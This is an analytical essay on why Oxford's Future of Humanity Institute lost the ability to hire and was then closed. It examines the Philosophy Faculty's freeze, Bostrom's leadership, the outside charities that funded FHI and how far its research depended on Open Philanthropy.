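Cotton-Barratt made the most serious criticism in his resignation letter, which he addressed to Bostrom and shared with staff and some of FHI's allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed the institute. If he was right, FHI was partly responsible for the shortage of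 appointments, even though the Faculty controlled them.

His criticism deserves weight because he had run one of FHI's largest programmes and was not hostile to the institute. In 2024 he told Ough that Bostrom had done "a great job building FHI". Cremer is harsher and considers Bostrom's leadership autocratic. She thinks his stubbornness suited a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a difficult political position.

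Bostrom called the letter well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm". It eventually reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom says it set FHI back administratively by about a year. That may be true, but it doesn't answer what Cotton-Barratt wrote about Bostrom's management. As a remedy, FHI's senior staff discussed having a chief executive take over the management while Bostrom continued to direct the research, but they never put this into practice.

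## Why did the Faculty freeze FHI's fundraising and hiring, and then close it?

Neither the Faculty nor the university has publicly explained the freeze on FHI's hiring and fundraising, which had done most of the damage to the institute before it closed. The university has given brief reasons for the closure. Former members of FHI have offered several explanations for the freeze, and some put much of the blame on the institute itself.

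### When did the freeze begin?

Sandberg dates the freeze to 2020 and Ough to late 2020, while a former employee wrote online that FHI had been unable to hire since some time in 2021. These dates are compatible, because the Faculty probably stopped approving new posts in the last months of 2020 while people who already had offers kept arriving for about a year. The employee received a job offer in about late 2020, started in October 2021 and thought few people had joined since. The Research Scholars Programme tried to recruit a new group in January 2021 and could not.

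Ough reports that the freeze was occasionally eased for short periods after negotiation. The limits on fundraising cannot have been absolute, at least on paper, because Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant for early-career programmes was to go through the university. Nobody has published the terms of the freeze, and accounts differ on who imposed it. FHI's closing statement and Sandberg both name the Faculty, but Ough names the university.

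Bostrom thinks the trouble began earlier. He told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when FHI faced new rules and procedures that he believed were there "to throw sand into the gears".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Chris Timpson becomes chair of the Faculty, and Open Philanthropy makes its largest award to FHI |
| 2019–2020 | New rules and procedures, by Bostrom's account |
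| Late 2020 | Freeze on hiring and fundraising |
| Early 2022 | Formal review of FHI |
| 2023 | The university suspends Bostrom, investigates him and clears him |
| Late 2023 | The Faculty decides not to renew the remaining contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

Most of FHI's contracts were so short that a freeze this long could nearly empty the institute without any further decision. Few contracts probably remained when the Faculty announced it would not renew them.

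### The case against the Faculty

Every former FHI staff member Ough interviewed believed the restrictions were meant to throttle the institute. Carrick Flynn, the administrator who dealt with the 308 emails, wrote in an online discussion of Sandberg's report that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform", according to *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, an article in Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper.

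The freeze on fundraising is the best evidence for this view. Universities normally want their researchers to bring in money, and the philosopher Richard Chappell wrote in the same discussion that such a ban sounded extremely unusual. He wondered whether the university had harmed its own finances for the sake of academic politics. An anonymous commenter asked instead what problems at FHI could have led the Faculty to take such an unusual step, and why nobody had solved them in the years that followed. An unusual sanction suggests that the Faculty was very unhappy with FHI, but the Faculty could have had good reasons.

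Most of the motives people have suggested are guesses. One former member of FHI wondered whether other academics resented its success. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which shared FHI's building, suspected that someone at Oxford had a personal grudge against the effective altruism movement.

Several of FHI's staff told Ough that relations worsened after Timpson became chair in 2018. That might have happened under any chair, because FHI began to need many more appointments from the Faculty's administrators that year, when Open Philanthropy awarded it £13.3 million and the Research Scholars Programme began.

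Some of the rules that annoyed FHI's staff probably reflected ordinary university caution. For example, after the institute moved to Trajan House in 2021, regulations barred them from using the building's nap room. That rule seems unlikely to have been meant to harm FHI, though people who already thought the Faculty was hostile may have seen it that way.

### The case against FHI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI for four years, thinks FHI brought much of the trouble on itself. When he arrived in 2011, his colleagues regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the administrator monthly to discuss FHI's plans. Nearly all of them turned out to be possible, though FHI sometimes had to follow a process it had been ignoring or tell somebody who needed to know.

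FHI had been causing this administrator a lot of extra work. If a researcher invites a foreign speaker without telling the administrator who handles visas, the researcher saves ten minutes, but the administrator may lose a day fixing the problem and will be less willing to help next time. After the monthly meetings began, the administrator regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines. One Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

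Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Bostrom's poor handling of the Faculty probably contributed more than anything else to FHI's closure. He called it "garden variety incompetence", though he later explained that he had taken the phrase from the question he was answering. In his view, Bostrom was right to defend FHI's intellectual independence, but was just as stubborn about fonts, expensive cups and administrative procedures that would hardly have affected the research. FHI treated many such matters as battles to win, so it had less goodwill to draw on when something important was at stake.

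Other evidence supports him. The university criticised FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty kept paying the monthly charges. These were small failings, but a faculty might reasonably hesitate to let an institute with such lapses hire dozens of staff.

Sandberg, who otherwise blames the Faculty's bureaucracy, concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics". He also writes that FHI made several serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university, because it misjudged how people would take what it said. He gives no examples, but he had little reason to invent a fault in his own institute. In his resignation letter of August 2021, Owen Cotton-Barratt blamed an "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty" for FHI's inability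 to hire or raise funds, according to the former employee who described the freeze online.

Flynn disagreed with Ó hÉigeartaigh about how to divide the blame, but urged others to take his experience seriously and credited him with helping to keep FHI alive through careful work on its relations with the Faculty. Flynn, who had done some of that work himself, compared it to being caught between two belt grinders, one bigger than the other. He presumably meant that FHI could be hard on its administrators too.

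The two men may disagree partly because they were at FHI at different times. Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings show that cooperation was possible in 2011, when FHI was small and needed few appointments. Flynn joined later and dealt with the Faculty while FHI was growing quickly. Ó hÉigeartaigh expects that by then both sides were too frustrated for the same approach to work. His account is strong evidence that FHI helped start the conflict, but weaker evidence that it could have ended the freeze by being more polite.

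### Too big for its host

In a personal essay on the closure, Sandberg compared Oxford to a coral reef whose many odd crevices shelter colourful fish. He described FHI as a fish that had grown too big for its hole and could either stay exposed to predators or enlarge the hole and upset the neighbours.

Ough writes that FHI became larger than the Faculty and attracted more attention and money. He gives no figures for the Faculty. Many Oxford philosophers also hold college posts, so the comparison depends on who is counted. FHI also employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. An academic from another department had the impression that the Faculty's philosophers "didn't have much regard for it".

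The Faculty and FHI also had very different ideas about hiring. Bostrom described the Faculty's approach as appointing someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retires forty years later, appointing someone else to teach it. He wanted to recruit quickly for whatever question seemed most important at the time. His description of the Faculty is a caricature, but the Faculty did have students to teach, and FHI's researchers had no duty to teach them.

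FHI's funding probably made these differences worse once most of it came without a requirement to produce academic papers. If FHI used Open Philanthropy's money to hire six biosecurity researchers, the Faculty still had to advertise the posts, convene the panels and draw up the contracts. In return, it might get no teaching and few papers in philosophy journals. The Faculty's administrative work grew as FHI raised more money.

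This explanation does not assume malice, and it fits the timing, because the freeze came soon after FHI reached its largest size. It explains less well why the freeze continued after FHI had shrunk. If growth had been the only problem, the Faculty could have let FHI hire replacements up to a fixed number. By then the Faculty must have had some other objection, or no longer trusted FHI to stay within a limit.

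### The appeal to the vice-chancellor

FHI tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to tell the vice-chancellor, who runs the university, that the institute should have more autonomy. FHI's staff told Ough that Oxford did not take this well. He gives no date for the request, though he describes it before he describes Cotton-Barratt's resignation in August 2021. There is no public record of what Open Philanthropy said.

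FHI's attempt was understandable, since the vice-chancellor was more likely to listen to a major donor than to the director of one institute. But Oxford tries to prevent donors from controlling what they fund. Open Philanthropy was not asking for control, but a funder that lobbies to change how the university manages its staff comes close to what the rules are meant to prevent. The Faculty would probably have seen the appeal as an attempt to use money to get round it.

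The appeal probably came after the freeze began, in which case it cannot have caused the freeze, but it may well have made the Faculty less willing to lift it.

FHI's senior staff also discussed moving the institute to one of Oxford's colleges, which are largely self-governing, and held talks with the physics department about a transfer there. Neither plan succeeded, and staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer to physics. If they were right, the Faculty had some motive besides getting rid of the work, since a transfer would have done that. But Ough reports only a suspicion, and the physicists may have decided that they did not want FHI either.

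### Bostrom's old email

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In the email he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur to show how he thought others would interpret that claim. Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, had found the email, and Bostrom expected it to become public. He repudiated the email, but some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, which one former member called "insensitive".

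The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI, and the university would not discuss the institute's position with his staff because that was a matter for the director. In August 2023 it told him it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. He then returned to work.

The email became public more than two years after the freeze began, and after the review of early 2022, so it cannot have caused either. It could have influenced the closure, since the Faculty decided within months of Bostrom's return not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had played any part and it said no. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that the affair can't have helped FHI win allies in Oxford, but that FHI's relations with the university were already highly dysfunctional. The affair also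 left FHI without its director for several months when its survival was in doubt.

### The review and the closure

The formal review of early 2022 might explain a great deal, but its findings are not public. Some people outside FHI assumed that it was routine and covered every department. The former employee was confident that it concerned FHI alone, partly because of an email the Faculty had sent to staff, but never heard the outcome. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that, before Bostrom's email became public, the university consulted him on FHI's position within Oxford and the options for its future. So the university was apparently still considering alternatives to closure more than a year after the freeze began.

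Little improved afterwards. FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022, and Lewis Hammond, one of its AI researchers, remembers the period as a "weird limbo". One day in March 2024, a university IT worker came to his desk, told him that FHI was closing and asked for his computer back. Bostrom was in the Alps working on a book. He told Ough that he was relieved, because he had expected the Faculty to let the institute "bleed out".

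In its public statement, the university praises FHI's contribution and predicts that researchers elsewhere in Oxford will continue the work. It also mentions regular reviews, but these are a procedure for deciding whether to close an institute, not a reason for closing FHI.

Bostrom says the university gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. FHI had lost most of its administrators, so the Faculty would have had to do more of their work. But FHI had money to pay for replacements, and the freeze had made it hard to hire them. The university was therefore short of capacity partly because of its own earlier decision.

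Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, which was to do "big-picture thinking" about the future of AI. Ough assumes that the lab was meant to replace FHI, with new staff and more attention to classical philosophy. The timing is weak evidence for this, because universities can take years to plan a new centre and interest in AI was high everywhere in 2024. But the Faculty could find room for a new group working on a subject close to FHI's, so it probably lacked the capacity, or the patience, to manage FHI in particular.

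### Was money the cause?

A shortage of money did not cause the freeze. FHI had more than it could spend, nearly all of it from outside the university. If the Faculty had worried about paying FHI's staff, it would have had good reason to let the institute raise more.

One outsider suggested that the freeze was part of a university-wide pause in hiring when the pandemic began. Such a pause might have delayed some of FHI's appointments in 2020, but it would not explain a ban on fundraising or limits that lasted for years.

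Overheads are a more serious possibility. Because philanthropists paid so little towards them, the Faculty may have been losing more money as FHI grew. However, neither FHI's staff nor the university has mentioned this as a reason. If it was a problem, the Faculty could also have asked for higher overhead charges, which Open Philanthropy could easily have afforded.

Oxford did not object to Open Philanthropy as a donor either. In March 2025, less than a year after FHI closed, Open Philanthropy recommended £4,251,555 over four years for a new programme on AI governance at the university, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). The programme was to support postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics. FHI had spent Open Philanthropy's money on similar people working on the same subject. But the new programme belongs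 to the Oxford Martin School, so it is better evidence of the university's attitude than of the Faculty's.

Money was still part of the cause, because it paid for the growth that put FHI and the Faculty under strain. But another institute in the Faculty shared some of FHI's donors and continued to hire.

### The comparison with GPI

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) studied how people can do the most good, using philosophy, economics and later psychology. It started in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to *Global Priorities Institute*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism. Like FHI, it belonged to the Faculty and had offices in Trajan House.

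GPI recruited new staff long after early 2021, according to the former FHI employee. Someone suggested that GPI could do this only because an outside foundation hired people on its behalf, but the employee believed that most or all of GPI's staff worked for the university.

GPI's experience is good evidence against several explanations of the freeze. The pandemic affected both institutes. If the Faculty had objected to effective altruism, it would have had at least as much reason to restrict GPI, which employed Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. The Faculty also had no general rule against appointments funded by philanthropists.

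GPI is less useful as evidence about fundraising, because some of its money did not go through Oxford. Open Philanthropy recommended £2,065,000 for GPI's running costs through an outside charity. It later recommended two more grants, totalling £2,395,000, through both the charity and the university. So Oxford was evidently willing to take at least some money for GPI.

The two institutes differed most obviously in their research. Philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) published in journals that other philosophers read and respect, such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. GPI's website also lists articles in leading economics journals. Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosophy professor, directed GPI before the economist Eva Vivalt took over. Ough calls GPI "less zany" than FHI and easier for other academics to understand.

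GPI may also have been easier to work with. Nobody has described its dealings with the Faculty in the way Ó hÉigeartaigh described FHI's, so we can't tell how much its conduct mattered and how much its conventional research did. But the comparison does suggest that the Faculty's quarrel was with FHI specifically. The most likely explanation is that FHI caused the Faculty a great deal of work for research that few of its philosophers valued, and made matters worse by being difficult about it. The Faculty may have had good reason to stop FHI from growing, but it has never explained why it kept the freeze in place while the institute shrank.

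GPI closed too, at the end of July 2025. Ough's book had presented it as having survived the Faculty's bureaucracy. The closing notice on GPI's website gives no reason for the closure and contains no complaint about Oxford, whereas FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty in its own notice. GPI's funders may have stopped paying, its researchers may have wanted to move on, or the Faculty may no longer have wanted an institute of this kind.

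If the Faculty forced GPI to close, FHI's bad manners would look less important, since a more conventional institute would also have been closed a year later. If GPI or its funders made the decision, the comparison between the two institutes would be largely unchanged. In either case, GPI could hire during years when FHI mostly could not. But GPI's closure makes it harder to argue that FHI could have been secure in the Faculty simply by publishing in the right journals and completing its paperwork.

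## How did FHI try to hold and spend money outside the university?

Oxford's financial and hiring rules apply to money the university holds and people it employs. FHI could avoid many of these rules if a donor gave to an independent charity that spent the money for the institute's benefit. The charity could pay for a programmer or a conference, for example, without giving FHI any cash.

This arrangement would have suited Jan Kulveit's Covid-19 forecasting project well. A charity could have taken the donation that the university found too difficult to accept and hired the outside software engineers Kulveit wanted, without any Oxford office having to classify the money or grade the jobs. Ough does not say whether anyone at FHI tried this.

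An outside charity can also hold reserves for years and pay more than Oxford's salary scale allows. But it can't give anyone an Oxford post, so if its employees need a university affiliation, FHI has to ask the university for one. The charity must handle its own payroll and visas, and its trustees have a legal duty to pursue its purposes, whatever FHI or a donor would prefer. The most important limit for FHI was that a charity can spend only what it receives. Oxford already held millions of pounds for FHI's work, and FHI had no power to move that money.

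### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in February 2017 to help university researchers with things their universities did slowly or not at all. BERI first helped the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI had organised its first conference at short notice and outside office hours, when no university staff were available, so BERI hired an event coordinator. A BERI web developer also took over CHAI's website from a student and usually made requested changes the same day.

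In its 2017 funding proposal, BERI attributed its speed to its small size and to having few restrictions on what it could fund. It planned to try people out for about two months before giving them larger projects, whereas Oxford had to complete a formal recruitment process before it could see how anyone worked. In the proposal, BERI offered researchers typesetters, illustrators and machine learning engineers. In a later call for applications, it also mentioned equipment, food and an Uber account.

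Researchers got these services free, but donors had to cover BERI's own overheads as well as the services. For its first year and a half, BERI wanted $162,490 for core operations and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI, so overheads would have taken 40% of the total. If it had also raised the further $245,810 it hoped to spend on contractors, that share would have fallen to 25%.

BERI expected FHI to be one of the main organisations it supported. In 2017 the two were developing a few small projects, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, FHI's director of research, hoped that Oxford might benefit as BERI grew. The clearest evidence of larger support is from the first half of 2021, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $495,000 for BERI's collaboration with FHI. At FHI's 2014 costs, that would have paid for four or five researchers for a year. It equals about 8% of the $6 million in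 support that BERI says it had given all its university partners by about 2023. The fund's list does not show what BERI bought for FHI or whom it employed.

In the same round, the fund recommended $182,000 for CSER, FHI's counterpart in Cambridge. Only $37,000 of that was to go through BERI, and the rest through Cambridge in America, which raises money for the university. The fund was evidently willing to support university groups through the usual channels, so it probably sent all of FHI's money through BERI because of the difficulties at Oxford.

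BERI relied heavily on FHI's own donors, so it gave FHI another way to receive their money rather than a new source of income. By July 2022, BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

### The Future of Humanity Foundation

BERI served many groups and chose which requests to accept. FHI's leaders also set up a British charity, the Future of Humanity Foundation. Companies House's *Future of Humanity Foundation* shows that its five directors took office on 25 March 2020. Bostrom, who became chair, and Tanya Singh, from FHI's operations staff, represented FHI. The other three were Tallinn; Nick Beckstead, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's major grants to FHI; and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian AI safety group.

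The Foundation registered as a charity on 23 November 2020. According to the Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation*, the charity's purpose is to advance education, including by supporting FHI and other projects on humanity's long-term survival. It can make grants, provide services, and sponsor or carry out research. These powers cover most of what an outside charity could do for FHI, and would also have let the Foundation support the institute's researchers if they left Oxford.

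The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended an early gift to the Foundation of $10,000 from Jed McCaleb in the first half of 2020. In the year to March 2022, the Foundation had an income of £270,351 and spent £72,821, slightly less than the cost of one FHI researcher at 2014 rates. The remaining £197,530 was almost three-quarters of its income. The Charity Commission says no trustee received any payment, but its summary does not break down the spending.

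The Foundation may have been saving on purpose. Unlike FHI's reserves within the university, its money could have paid for someone without the Faculty's approval. The Foundation may also have had few suitable things to buy, since FHI most needed university staff.

The Foundation filed its 2022 accounts on time, in January 2023, but by August 2025 it had not filed accounts for either of the next two years. The Charity Commission's *Governance Future of Humanity Foundation* shows that its reporting was 850 days overdue by May 2026. Singh had left FHI in June 2022, and Oxford suspended Bostrom in 2023, so perhaps nobody was left to do the paperwork.

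The Foundation seems to have played little part in what came after FHI. Bostrom went on to work at a new organization, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $170,000 for it in 2024, to be paid through another charity, Lightcone Infrastructure, and $60,000 in 2025, to be paid directly. The Foundation's purposes would have allowed it to receive this money, so it was probably inactive by then.

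### The administrative grant of 2021

In November 2021 Open Philanthropy sent $400,000 for FHI's administration and operations through Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), a charity previously called the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy has not explained why it chose this charity over the Future of Humanity Foundation, but Effective Ventures was better equipped to employ people. Its *Trustees' and Strategic Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) lists a firm of immigration solicitors in Oxford among the charity's advisers. The Future of Humanity Foundation gave the London office of a law firm, Bates Wells, as its address.

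The grant was worth roughly £300,000, enough to pay about four people for a year at FHI's 2014 costs. Outside administrators could book a venue or organise a seminar, but someone with authority in the Faculty still had to approve university spending and process university contracts. When Singh left seven months later, FHI had to rely on the part-time administrator sent by the Faculty, so the grant evidently had not provided anyone who could take over her work.

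In 2021, before the AI governance team left, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $4.3 million for FHI, not counting a small grant for a survey. About $1.2 million of this was to go through outside charities, and the other $3.1 million, for early-career programmes, was to go through Oxford. Even after the freeze began, most of FHI's new money was going to the university.

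### The AI governance team leaves

Allan Dafoe's Governance of AI Program, FHI's largest team, left Oxford in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg, who is hardly neutral, says it left to escape the Faculty's restrictions and has had great success since. The team had an obvious reason to leave, because outside the university it could appoint people, set their pay and sign contracts without the Faculty. At the time, the rest of FHI could barely recruit.

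In return, the team gave up Oxford's payroll, premises and name. Its researchers no longer had university posts, which might matter if they wanted to pursue academic careers or supervise doctoral students. They probably needed Oxford less than FHI's philosophers did, because much of their work was for governments and AI companies. The team also had to raise its own funds, since the university held the money it had already received from Open Philanthropy's 2018 award.

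The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations show how one part of its funding changed.

| Year | Firm award | Matching pledge | Paid through |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021, within FHI | $270,000 | None | BERI |
| Second half of 2021 | $591,000 | None | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2023 | $121,000 | None | Effective Ventures |
| 2025 | $60,000 | Up to $696,000 | Its own corporation |
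| 2026 | $552,000 | Up to $274,000 | Its own corporation |

An existing charity could receive donations for the team, so the team did not have to build a complete organisation of its own before leaving. By 2025, the team had a corporation that could receive donations directly.

The centre can hire as soon as it has the money, but its funding is still uncertain and it has to keep finding donors. The fund recommended nothing for it in 2022 or 2024. In 2025 and 2026 the fund recommended up to $1.58 million, all from Tallinn, but $970,000 of this was matching pledges, which the centre would receive only if it raised money elsewhere.

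Sandberg sees handing over a mature subject as part of FHI's purpose, and compares the institute to a greenhouse for seedlings. But if the team left when it did because of the Faculty, FHI did not really choose the timing.

### The plans that failed

FHI's senior staff considered transferring to the Faculty of Physics or a college, and also considered taking the whole institute out of Oxford. According to Ough, none of these plans happened.

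If FHI had moved to Physics, a different faculty would have processed its appointments, but the pay scale, accounting rules and checks on donors would have stayed the same. The move might still have been enough, because the Faculty of Philosophy seems to have been the main obstacle. A college could have offered more independence, since Oxford's colleges employ their own staff and manage their own money. FHI would also have kept its connection with the university. But the college would have had to take responsibility for a group that depended on temporary grants and had already fallen out with one host.

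FHI could have left Oxford instead of finding another part of the university to take it in, with the Future of Humanity Foundation as the legal body for an independent institute. Money would have been a problem at first. At 2014 costs, an institute of 17 people, roughly FHI's size in 2017 and again in mid-2022, would have needed £1.3 million a year, so the Foundation's £197,530 surplus would have lasted less than two months.

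Open Philanthropy could easily have paid the rest, and had already supported the governance team after similar difficulties with the Faculty. The more serious obstacle was the staff's attachment to Oxford. While they waited, researchers kept leaving as their contracts ended, so there was less of the institute left to move.

### Did the outside money ease the conflict?

Outside charities should have reduced the Faculty's workload. Its staff had one fewer appointment to process for every contractor BERI hired for FHI, and they no longer had to administer FHI's largest group, the governance team, after it left.

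The Faculty might still have disliked the arrangement because Oxford received no infrastructure charge for posts outside the university. At the 2014 rate, five such posts would have cost Oxford £40,000 a year in lost charges, although it would also have had fewer employees to support. The Faculty may also have worried about people who worked closely with FHI but did not have to follow university rules. If it already thought FHI ignored procedures, it could have seen a separate charity chaired by FHI's director as another way of avoiding them.

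However, there is no direct evidence that the Faculty objected. Ough reports that FHI annoyed Oxford by asking Open Philanthropy to approach the vice-chancellor, but mentions no complaint about BERI or the Foundation. GPI, in the same Faculty, also received money through an outside charity and continued to hire. More recently, Open Philanthropy has funded BERI's work with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $311,000 for the same initiative through the university's development trust. Using an outside charity does not, by itself, seem to turn Oxford against a research group.

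The timing fits more than one explanation. BERI was developing projects with FHI by 2017, about three years before the freeze. The Foundation's directors took office several months before Ough's date for the freeze, so they could not have been reacting to it. They may have been preparing for one, since some of FHI's staff had predicted a hiring freeze in 2019 and Bostrom says the Faculty's rules were already tightening. Or they may have wanted a more convenient way to receive donations. The Faculty could have seen the new charity as a sign that FHI meant to escape its control, but nobody has said that it did. The Foundation became a registered charity only in late November 2020, about when the freeze began, so it had little opportunity to provoke the freeze.

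## How dependent was FHI on its funders, and did they shape its research?

FHI usually depended on one funder far more than on the others. Until about 2015 this was the Martin School, and from 2017 it was Open Philanthropy. Neither seems to have told FHI what to study, but Open Philanthropy's money affected which parts of the institute grew.

### The ledger

This table lists the awards whose size is known, by the date the funder made them. The 2018 figure is the amount Open Philanthropy committed, not the higher maximum it announced.

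| Funder | Before 2016 | Share | From 2016 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School | £2.50m | 37% | None | 0% |
| European Research Council | £1.48m | 22% | None | 0% |
| Future of Life Institute | £1.20m | 18% | £0.17m | 1% |
| Amlin | £0.90m | 13% | None | 0% |
| Private individuals | £0.76m | 11% | Not known | |
| Open Philanthropy | None | 0% | £15.89m | 94% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | None | 0% | £0.78m | 5% |
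| **Total** | **£6.84m** | | **£16.84m** | |

The 2015 grants from FLI are converted at $1.50 to the pound, the rate Oxford used, and the European grant at €1.40, roughly the rate when Bostrom won it. Later dollar awards are converted at $1.30, except where Open Philanthropy gave a figure in pounds. Open Philanthropy converted its 2017 grant at about $1.23. Using that rate throughout would add about £0.7 million to Open Philanthropy's total and leave its share the same.

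Several sums are missing because nobody has published them, including FHI's share of the ENHANCE project's funding, both Leverhulme grants and the small public donations of later years. The FLI figure is too high because it includes Cambridge's share of the funding for the joint AI centre.

Open Philanthropy gave 67% of the £23.7 million in known awards, and the Martin School gave 11%. Elon Musk's part of the FLI money comes to about 4% of the total.

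Counting grants by award date makes the change in 2016 look more sudden than it was. FHI won the European and FLI grants in the second half of 2015 but spent nearly all of the money after that year. If both grants are spread evenly over their terms, only about £200,000 falls before 2016. On that basis, the Martin School supplied 57% of FHI's known income up to the end of 2015, and Open Philanthropy supplied 82% of the money available afterwards. Even if FHI never spent £5 million of Open Philanthropy's money, that funder's share after 2015 would still be about three-quarters.

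### Why the sources disagree about early income

Sandberg attributes 60% of FHI's funding for 2005–2016 to the Martin School, but he counts only the School, Amlin and private donors. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that "the bulk" of FHI's funding came from academic grants. It listed the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust, FLI and several individuals as FHI's other current funders, but not the Martin School or Amlin.

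Most of the disagreement is about dates. By March 2017 the Martin School and Amlin had stopped paying. The European grant was worth about £295,000 a year and the FLI grants about £400,000, together roughly 70% of a budget of about £1 million. Open Philanthropy's description is therefore accurate for 2017 if it counted FLI's awards as academic grants. That would be reasonable, since researchers competed for them and outside experts reviewed the proposals. Without FLI's awards, the European grant was about 30% of the budget, and the Leverhulme Trust would have had to provide a great deal to make up the difference.

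The two sources may also use different labels. Beckstead's notes from April 2014 divide FHI into its core research, the future technology programme and the Amlin collaboration. Sandberg counts the technology programme's funding as Martin School money and the collaboration's as Amlin's. Someone else could call both academic grants, because each paid university researchers to carry out an agreed programme. By that definition, academic grants probably supplied more than 80% of FHI's budget in 2014.

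ENHANCE is harder to account for because its value to FHI is unknown. The Martin School's share of FHI's funding before 2016 would fall below half only if ENHANCE and any other missing grants totalled more than £630,000, about what the School paid FHI in three years under its first grant. That seems a lot for an institute with three salaried researchers, so the School probably provided most of FHI's early money, though perhaps less than 60%.

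### Freedom from the funder, from fashion and from the Faculty

Suppose an FHI researcher wants to spend two years studying whether a computer program could suffer. A funder can prevent this by paying only for work on insurance. Reviewers and appointment panels can prevent it if they follow academic fashion and don't recognise the question as philosophy. The Faculty can prevent it by refusing to approve the post. Money that removes one of these obstacles may leave the others in place.

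Bostrom told Ough that James Martin's money created "a little space" for full-time work on big-picture questions. Such money was hard to find elsewhere because, as Sandberg points out, academic funders prefer subjects that already have prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home discipline. FHI began with none of these. Even with Martin's money, its early researchers still felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise.

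The School may also have given FHI some protection within the university. Sandberg describes the School as cutting through the walls between faculties and colleges. There is no record of it taking FHI's side against the Faculty, but as part of Oxford it was in a position to do so. Open Philanthropy was an outsider, and Oxford reacted badly when it approached the vice-chancellor on FHI's behalf.

Competitive research grants tied FHI to academic standards more closely than its other funding did. Their effect on its choice of topics varied. Amlin funded work on an insurance problem, while the European Research Council funded a very broad project. Unlike philanthropic gifts, the grants also earned FHI some respect in the Faculty.

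Open Philanthropy's money freed many researchers from having to please other academics, and the fields it funded were broad enough for most of what FHI wanted to do. But the money also made FHI more dependent on the Faculty, because FHI could collect part of the 2018 award only by hiring, which depended on the Faculty. Only the fairly small amount of funding that went through outside charities reduced this dependence.

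Sandberg writes that FHI was free to expand as it thought best, with money from a foundation "aligned with FHI's mission". That is probably how it felt, but a funder that agrees with its grantee has no reason to interfere. FHI's freedom would have been tested only if it had wanted to do something Open Philanthropy thought was a mistake, and no such case is known.

### The people FHI and Open Philanthropy shared

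The two organisations had ties three years before the first grant. In September 2013 Carl Shulman, a research associate at FHI, briefed GiveWell, the charity evaluator that set up Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures. GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013) records that they discussed how likely global catastrophes were and how much future generations matter morally. One of the GiveWell analysts present was Alexander Berger, who later became Open Philanthropy's chief executive.

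Nick Beckstead is the most important link between FHI and its funders. In April 2014 he was a research fellow at FHI and a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to his *About Me* page, he became an early employee of Open Philanthropy later that year. He then investigated FHI's 2017 general support grant and, according to Open Philanthropy, the much larger 2018 award. He had twice recommended FHI for funding when he joined the board of its support charity, the Future of Humanity Foundation, in 2020. The Charity Commission lists both him and Bostrom as trustees.

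At least three other people from FHI went to work for the funder:

- **Daniel Dewey** became a grant investigator. He handled, for example, a $250,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended to BERI for machine learning engineers.
- **Andrew Snyder-Beattie** spent five years at FHI, latterly as director of research. He went on to lead biosecurity funding, according to Open Philanthropy's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*.
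- **Joseph Carlsmith**, a former research assistant at FHI, joined Open Philanthropy as a research analyst in September 2018, two months after the largest award.

There is no sign that any of these three investigated an award to FHI. The field was also very small, and a grantmaker who had never worked in it would have struggled to judge the research. Beckstead's inside knowledge may have made him a better critic. His 2017 assessment warned that junior staff got little guidance and that much of FHI's best work came from one man, problems an outsider could easily have missed.

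But a former colleague may also overrate an institute, perhaps because he shares its view of what matters. FHI's values and its focus on effective altruism were part of the case for the 2017 grant. A sceptical reviewer might have asked for more evidence that the work was useful to people who did not share those values.

### Did Open Philanthropy disclose the ties?

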